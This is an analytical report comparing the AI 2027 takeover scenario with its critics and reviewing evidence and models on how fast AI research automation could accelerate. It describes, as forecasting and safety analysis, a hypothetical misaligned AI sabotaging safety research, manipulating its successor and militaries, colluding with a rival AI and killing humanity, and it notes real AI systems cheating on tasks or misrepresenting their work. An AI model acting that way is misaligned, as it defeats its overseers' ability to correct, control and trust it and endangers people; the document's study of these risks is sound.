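# The premises on which fast AI takeover scenarios and their slow or defended counter-scenarios disagree

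## Three kinds of scenario and the premises they rest on

An AI takeover scenario is an account, usually told year by year, of how artificial intelligence systems could come to control the world's institutions and resources against their developers' wishes. Forecasters write these scenarios to make a general worry specific enough to criticise. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates its own research, and its systems soon far exceed human ability. In the worse of the two endings, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend) kills almost everyone in 2030.

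Two other works of the same year describe different futures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after AI 2027. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have treated the essay as the main reply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually through society, like electricity, and to matter about as much. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, grants for the sake of argument that AI becomes enormously powerful within a few years, but disputes that humanity must then lose.

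### The causal chain of AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The race ending, in which humanity loses, depends on seven steps.

1. AI takes over programming. By March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold. Human staff stay on because research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running, proves harder to train.
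2. Research accelerates. Agent-3 quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in the methods that turn computing power into capable AI. By September its successor, Agent-4, raises the factor to about fifty, or a year's progress every week. The gain would be larger still if experiments did not have to compete for scarce computing power.
3. Superhuman systems appear. A single copy of Agent-4 does AI research better than any person. Agent-5 follows in November 2027 and by mid-2028 is far beyond the best humans in every field.
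4. Misalignment goes unheeded. OpenBrain wants its models to follow a written specification, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions its training process cannot tell honest answers from answers that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own, sabotages some of the company's safety research and prepares to make its successor serve Agent-4. Monitors notice. The evidence is circumstantial, however, and the company's leaders weigh it against a rival only two months behind.
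5. Governments race. Chinese spies have already stolen an earlier model, and Washington answers with cyberattacks and tighter export controls. When a frightened Chinese leadership offers large concessions in return for a pause, the American president refuses.
6. AI gains physical power. Each country's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special zones in which AI directs the factories, and by the end of 2028 these produce a million robots a month. The two AIs, both misaligned, then broker a peace treaty that replaces them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves their goals.
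7. Humans lose. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds the remaining people an obstacle to its expansion and kills them with biological weapons.

The second, "slowdown" ending branches off between steps 4 and 5, in October 2027. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the press, a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the model. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending, and 6–4 to stop and reassess in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain then cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in outside experts, questions isolated copies until their stories contradict each other, and shuts the model down. Its replacement reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is planning, but is much weaker at first, speeding up research about 20-fold compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. To protect its lead,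 the government transfers the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but a small committee of executives and officials is in charge of it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the other ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They do not recommend either ending. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, said they aimed for a story as plausible as its level of detail allows, and that every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

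The same caution applies to the date in the title. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their mode, the year they thought most likely, and that their medians were later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of having happened, and it falls after the mode when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Thomas Larsen. These dates are for strong AGI, meaning AI that does virtually everything top humans can do in the cloud, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median was still 2027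 when drafting began in January 2024 and moved to 2028 shortly before release. The forecasts then moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier in the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

### AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give an account of cause and effect rather than a dated story, and they regard their position and that of AI 2027 as rival worldviews that do not mix. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, they restate its core claims that a long causal chain separates gains in AI capability from effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it.

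The chain has four stages. Invention produces new methods and model capabilities, as with large language models. Innovation turns those capabilities into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals learn to use the products and change their habits, as when people without programming training begin to make simple apps. In adaptation, organisations, laws and whole industries change to fit the technology. Narayanan's slides on the essay give "extreme personalization" as the example of adaptation, presumably meaning software made for a single user. Early adoption and adaptation together make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, including the changes needed to use it.

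Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption follows a different logic from advances in capabilities, because it depends on how fast people change their behaviour and firms find new business models. A company can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but this completes only the product stage, since the users' workflows and the rules they work under don't change as quickly. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often needs collective action. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

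Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to respond and many places at which to do so. They think this holds even if AI begins to improve its own design, because the bottlenecks that matter lie outside the AI system and redesigning it would not remove them. AI 2027 assumes instead that once steps 1 to 3 have happened, the systems are capable enough to clear most later obstacles themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI builds better AI. In the joint statement with the AI 2027 team, they also agree that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology. But they doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory. They argue that such a system would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop.

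Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the essay that people can have control without alignment, by using outside safeguards to limit what an AI system can do instead of relying on its goals being good. They describe this as not particularly hard. The economic and safety arguments share few premises, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader may coherently accept one and reject the other. Someone could expect offices and hospitals to take decades to adopt AI and still doubt that safeguards would hold against a system like Agent-4 inside the company that built it.

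### Buterin's reply

Buterin objects that in the race ending of AI 2027, the leading AI acquires almost unlimited economic and destructive power in about three years, while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. Yet an infographic accompanying the scenario has cancer and ageing cured, and mind uploading available, by 2029. Buterin argues that a civilisation with such advanced medicine would have better defences against an engineered plague than the public health system of 2025. He adds that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors by then. Most critics of AI 2027 attack its speed, but Buterin sets aside both that question and whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default. He does expect events to take longer than the scenario allows,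 and thinks his case grows stronger the longer they take.

Buterin makes the argument separately for disease, hacking and persuasion, and attaches three conditions to it. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security. The leading AI must not be able to disable every other defence at once by hacking. It also must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin argues that a high chance of an attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already holds a strong position and has much to lose, though he does not promise that people would come through such a conflict well.

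Buterin therefore disagrees with the hopeful ending of AI 2027 as well as the bleak one. In the hopeful "slowdown" ending, safety comes from merging rival projects into a single leader and then making sure that leader is aligned. Buterin considers this plan dangerous because it removes the other centres of power that could act if the single leading AI turned out badly.

### Load-bearing assumptions

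Most of the hundreds of details in a scenario could change without much consequence. An assumption is load-bearing if reversing it, with the rest of the scenario held fixed, changes how the scenario ends. The dates in AI 2027 are not load-bearing, because humanity would still lose if every event happened four years later, in the same order and with the same gaps. (A later start would matter if the defenders used the extra years to prepare, but that would change more than the dates.) The committee vote is load-bearing, because AI 2027 reaches a different ending when it reverses the vote, although that ending also assumes that the safer training methods work and that the government protects OpenBrain's lead.

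Buterin's objection provides a test case for whether the race ending would still happen if the people under threat had AI of nearly equal strength. All the ending's premises stay in place, including the fast research, the misaligned Agent-4 and the vote to carry on.

One detail of the scenario suggests that it would not. Kokotajlo and colleagues portray their AIs as extremely cautious. Agent-5 passes up a coup it could plausibly have won, because humans might still shut it down, and Consensus-1 delays its attack until success is nearly certain. A credible defence deters attackers this cautious.

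AI 2027 includes a second powerful AI, but it doesn't prevent the takeover. DeepCent's model is mildly superhuman by early 2028 and recognises exactly what Agent-5 is doing. It is also misaligned, so it strikes a bargain with Agent-5 at the expense of both countries' populations. If all the leading systems come out of similar training with similar faults, the second-strongest AI is another attacker, and the filters and secure software that people ask it for may arrive late or have security holes. The takeover would then still happen even if the second AI were nearly as strong as the first. It therefore depends on no AI being both close to the leader in strength and loyal to people, rather than on one AI getting far ahead.

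The example also shows a problem with the test, which is that some premises cannot be changed without changing others. In September 2027 OpenBrain leads by two months, which at fifty times the unassisted pace amounts to about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Anyone who assumes nearly equal defenders must therefore also assume a slower acceleration, a gap of days instead of months, or a steady spread of the leader's advances to others. Buterin openly accepts the last of these and argues that such spread is necessary to keep a balance of power.

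### The premises in dispute

Most of the disagreement is over nine premises. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says the group's scenario depends chiefly on adoption by AI companies, government and the military. This dependence affects what the fifth premise requires.

| Premise | What a fast takeover needs | Narayanan and Kapoor | Buterin |
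|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of research | AI takes over coding, then the rest of AI research, within a few years | Doubt it, but do not rest their case on it | Expects it later than 2027; grants it for argument |
| Acceleration | Automated research speeds itself up until AI is far beyond human ability | Deny it: the decisive bottlenecks lie outside the AI | Grants it for argument |
| Physical limits | Scarce computing power and real-world data slow research less than AI labour speeds it up | Deny it: learning from the real world sets the pace | Does not contest it |
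| Reliability | Systems work alone for long periods without serious failures | Deny that high test scores show this | Does not contest it |
| Adoption | Use by AI companies, government and the military is enough; the wider economy can lag | Deny it: large effects come only through slow diffusion | Does not contest it, and needs defences to spread quickly as well |
| Alignment | Ordinary training yields misaligned AI, and nobody stops it in time | Grant that AI may well be misaligned; deny that this decides the outcome, since outside safeguards can contain it | Sets the question aside and supposes a misaligned leader |
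| Power | Superior ability turns into control of institutions and factories | Deny it: people can keep the limits on AI's power outside its reach | Grants great power; denies that only the leader gains it |
| Defence | Nobody with comparable AI can resist or deter an attack | Favour general resilience; do not rest their case on a contest between AIs | Denies it; this is the centre of the reply |
| Government | Officials learn too little too late, or choose to race | Deny that this is settled: slow deployment leaves many points at which to act | Treats it as open; favours treaties on advanced hardware and warns against racing |

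Narayanan and Kapoor dispute several early premises of the fast takeover scenario, about steps that come before very capable AI has had much effect on the world. Buterin accepts most of the premises and disputes the scenario near its end. Evidence against one reply can therefore leave the other unaffected. For example, a clear demonstration that AI research had begun to accelerate itself would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology thesis, as they concede, but not Buterin's argument, which already assumes this acceleration.

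A sceptic also cannot simply combine the two replies, because Buterin's defences are themselves technologies that have to diffuse. Someone must install the filters, replace the insecure software and persuade officials to use AI advisers loyal to them. If institutions adopt new technology as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they will adopt protection slowly too. An AI company using its own models in its own data centres faces few of these delays. Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but answers that AI 2027 does not describe today's world. That answer works only if city governments, hospitals and building owners can move as fast as the scenario assumes the attacker can.

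## How much of AI research machines can do

The first premise in dispute is how much of AI research can be automated. This research includes writing code, running experiments, choosing what to try next and judging what the results mean. At the end of 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and runs many experiments once a person has set the goal. People still make most of the decisions about what to try next and do much of the work of judging results.

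### Writing code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026. At the start of 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The 80 per cent figure counts lines that entered production software. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

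The share of code lines written by AI does not measure how much faster the work went. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, suggested some reasons in a July note. AI may need more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. Much of the new code may also be low-stakes work that nobody would have written before, worth perhaps 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to them for that long, so Claude did not save four years of research.

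Other companies have released vaguer information. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", including the training and evaluation of future models. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, "to different degrees depending on the task". Both statements describe how widely staff use AI, not how much of the work it does.

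### Running experiments

Anthropic tests every new model on the same program, which trains a small AI system. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This comparison is more informative than the size of the speedups, which depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so real training runs have not sped up 52-fold.

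In another study, Anthropic also left AI to propose and design every experiment. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

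A computer can calculate the score in both exercises, so an AI system can try thousands of variations and keep what works. AI does less well where nobody can supply such a score. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

One company figure is meant to cover research and development as a whole. Chan and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, report that the share of this work that AI completed at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This is a stricter standard than the share of code, which counts a line as Claude's even when an engineer specified the task closely and corrected the result, so the two figures are compatible. Benjamin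 Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But five months is a short record, and the tasks that AI takes over last will probably be the hardest.

Chan and colleagues find that the best AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. They cite outside tests and OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. They also complain that companies still report such indicators incompletely and unevenly, which makes it hard to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

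### Choosing what to try and judging results

Anthropic says that the main advantage humans have for now is research taste, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. In AI 2027, this is the skill that keeps human staff at work.

Anthropic tested how well Claude does one part of AI research, choosing the next step. It used real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. It preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time,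 and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

Every moment in the sample was one at which a researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The test gives some evidence of improvement from one model to the next, but it covers small decisions within a project, not which project to start.

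Preliminary results from P-Zero Research are more favourable to AI. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reports that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks whose answers can be verified. After seeing the work, his colleague Eli Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI research taste improves. The restriction to verifiable tasks matters here too, because researchers often cannot tell for months whether they chose the right direction.

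AI has also begun to judge finished work. An automated reviewer at Anthropic reads proposed changes to the codebase, and the company estimates the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People still have to check much of the output, partly because AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, as Chan and colleagues point out. The volume of new code at Anthropic has made human review a bottleneck.

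### Why the estimates of the speed-up disagree

Forecasters use "uplift" to mean the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, so 2x means twice as fast. Estimates made during 2026 range from 1.04x to about 12x.

The lowest estimates of the speedup from AI come from a controlled study. METR had experienced open-source developers do some of their tasks with AI and others without it, and compared the times. The AI Futures Project puts the speedup at 1.04x to 1.2x. METR believes this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a February update, METR (2026) proposed shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to reduce this problem.

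Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the low-value extra code. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May put the value of their work with AI at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate AI's help. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of its staff survey.

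Timing explains part of the gap. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day METR published its update, so the developers in the study cannot have used it. In September 2025, a group of the Anthropic staff who used its coding agent most gave a median estimate of only 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to the top of METR's range. The study and the staff estimates therefore agree fairly well about the models of 2025, but it is unclear whether the models of 2026 brought a jump as large as the staff believe.

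The measures also cover different things. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half eight times faster. The week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, an overall speed-up of 1.8x. Under this limit, known as Amdahl's law, even instant coding could not raise the speed-up above 2x unless the researcher changed how the week was spent. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's figures, arguing that coding is one part of AI research and that its share shrinks as AI takes it over.

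A company's progress depends on more than its researchers' speed, since experiments need computing power and larger training runs improve models without new ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this overall progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup drops to 1.4x when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

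If the company as a whole moves twice as fast, its researchers must have sped up even more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works out how much more in three steps.

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. For AI to double the total, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
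2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not speed up, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts it at about 10x.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff now give about 12x, which fits. But it is very uncertain how much researcher uplift is needed to double overall progress. METR guesses about 3.5x in its July note, Ryan Greenblatt puts the figure at around 5x in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and Anthropic's estimate in the spring implied something like 40x. Because these figures differ so much, even a firm measurement of the company's pace would reveal little about how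 much faster its researchers work.

### Dating the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's forecasts centre on a milestone called the Automated Coder. A system reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its mid-2026 update, the group uses three methods to estimate when this will happen.

The original method uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The group extrapolates this to the level at which it thinks human coders become dispensable. But nobody knows what that level is, and forecasters disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. The measurements are also getting worse. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, and its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities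 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The forecasters then guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on prices, profit margins and the share of computing power that serves customers, as well as on AI's coding ability.

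The group gives most weight to the third method, which extrapolates coding uplift. Its simplest version has three inputs, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates for them are as follows.

- Present uplift is 2x. Kokotajlo treats METR's 1.04x as roughly a lower bound and sets it against the staff survey's 4x and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x for all AI research labour.
- The excess over 1 doubles every five months. Anthropic's two staff surveys imply about two months, or about three and a half after a correction for Mythos Preview being ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate partly out of deference to colleagues.
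- The Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The group's full model gives 32x.

The method tracks the uplift's excess over 1 because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help. Going from 2x to 20x means the excess grows from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, or roughly spring 2028 if the count starts in mid-2026. Starting from 1.2x, the excess has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 months.

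| Uplift at the start | Where the figure comes from | Months to 20x, doubling every 5 months | Months to 20x, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's study, low end | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2x | METR's study, high end | 33 | 23 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 15 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 13 | 9 |
| 12x | Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 4 | 3 |

The rows start at different times, so their dates differ by less than their waiting times do. METR's 1.2x describes the tools of early 2026 at the latest, and 33 months from February 2026 is November 2028, about half a year after Kokotajlo's date. The 12x in the last row covers research work generally, not just coding. If it is accurate, the milestone is months away.

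If staff always exaggerate the excess by the same proportion, their answers still give the right doubling time. But the two Anthropic surveys polled different groups, and a small shift in how people answer would change the trend considerably. The extrapolation also assumes that the last coding tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which has made him slightly more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for each method, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Kokotajlo also uses a cruder check, which compares the pace of real events with the pace in AI 2027. The group judges that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent, the Automated Coder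 would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028.

Halstead is less certain, giving a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. He lowered these from the model's figures of 70 and nearly 90 per cent. Lifland also expects the milestone later than the model's forecast, because the model may contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data could slow progress. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

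The forecasts also predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, which surprised several specialists. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra thinks a naive reading of the assessment points to much earlier dates than the AI Futures Project has projected, although that depends on whether the speed-up compounds.

Sceptics doubt that more automation of this kind leads to machines that can do research alone. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is quoted in Scientific American accusing the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Wiblin, who takes the possibility seriously, argues that some long and messy research tasks could lag behind software engineering by many years. An Automated Coder would not have to do those tasks, since the definition covers only coding. In a November test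 of real work reported on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, none of the six models met the standard a research group sets its employees when given the group's own tasks.

Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, AI could greatly speed up research while people still choose the problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic researchers interviewed by METR described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

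## Whether automated research speeds itself up

AI that does AI research speeds up progress, and it may also build better AI researchers that speed it up further. If each improvement arrives sooner than the one before, without any added computing hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. AI 2027 relies on such a loop to take algorithmic progress from four to fifty times the normal pace within about six months. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work, which may be enough to stop the loop.

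### The feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the non-profit research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy example to show when automated research speeds itself up. One AI researcher writes a paper a month. Every few papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, and so two months. If the second takes six papers and the third 18, the growing team needs three months and then four and a half, and progress fizzles out. If the second takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the team needs one and a half months and then just over one. Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last.

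Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for technological progress in a whole economy. For AI software, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets researcher productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 1.6 times as much, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of efficiency halves each time efficiency quadruples.

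While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, L depends on the software itself. If C is the fixed amount of computing power, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, since doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). As efficiency improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

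Researchers can estimate r from the period before automation. If software improved at a steady rate, growth in the research workforce must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. r then equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research workforce. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the research workforce doubles every two years, r is 2.

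Some of this literature uses r differently. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which this report calls q. The threshold is the same, because q passes 1 exactly when r does, but the values differ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4 and q is 1.2.

### A worked example

Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year at the moment of full automation. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, and the same gain multiplies the growth rate by 10^−0.1, or about 0.8. The table shows the total gain in efficiency since automation for both cases and for r = 1.

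| Years since automation | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8x | 3x | 3.5x |
| 2 | 7.3x | 9x | 18x |
| 3 | 17x | 27x | 220x |
| 4 | 38x | 81x | 38,000x |

After one year the three cases are too close to tell apart with today's measurements of software progress, but after four years they differ widely. With r = 1.4, efficiency reaches infinity after 1/(0.2 × ln 3) years, or about 4.5. Automation would probably also bring a sudden increase in research labour. If this made progress five times faster from the start, each row of the table would cover about ten weeks instead of a year, and efficiency in the r = 1.4 case would reach infinity after about 0.9 years.

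Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation must stop fitting before the date when it predicts an infinite value, most likely because efficiency approaches some upper limit and the curve flattens into an S shape. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year. The equation also implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress at once, but researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ord similarly notes that the equation leaves out the time each turn of the loop takes.

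The model eventually fails, but Ord argues that if the upper limit is far away, the equation might first hold over an enormous range of capabilities, though only for a short time. He also shows that efficiency can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. This would happen if AI researchers picked up ideas from one another, so that each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their total number. Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound because it covers AI researchers becoming more numerous but not more intelligent.

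### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson take their main estimate of r from an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition between 2012 and 2022, when the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field gives an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's estimates for four other areas of computing run from 0.8 to 3.5. Eth and Davidson also roughly calculate an r of 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent. They warn against putting much weight on this figure.

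Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps by as much again for new capabilities, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They lowered this range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, because past researchers had more computing power to experiment with every year. They consider an explosion fairly likely but say nobody can be confident either way, and they admit that the formula itself may be wrong.

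Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models by counting published papers or their authors. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
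| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI's analyses | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| | Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| | Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| | Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Eth and Davidson, overall | AI software, fixed hardware | | 0.5–2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.2–1.9 across the three fields | 0.73–2.09 |
| | Reinforcement learning | | 0.38–2.71 |
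| | Language models | | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill distrust their own estimates. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that every transformer uses. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume it was constant. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025, and the growth rates they used imply an r of about 0.95. They then calculated what happens if computing power stops growing and labour can only partly make up for it. Under one common assumption, every estimate falls by two-thirds, to below 1.

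The available data also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can operate a trained system, but the estimates for AI mostly track how efficiently it can train one. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether r is similar for the two. They also list other errors that could go either way. Rapid growth in computing power probably made r look too high. But if a thousand mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, a gain in capability is worth more than the extra copies the model counts, and the true r is higher than estimated.

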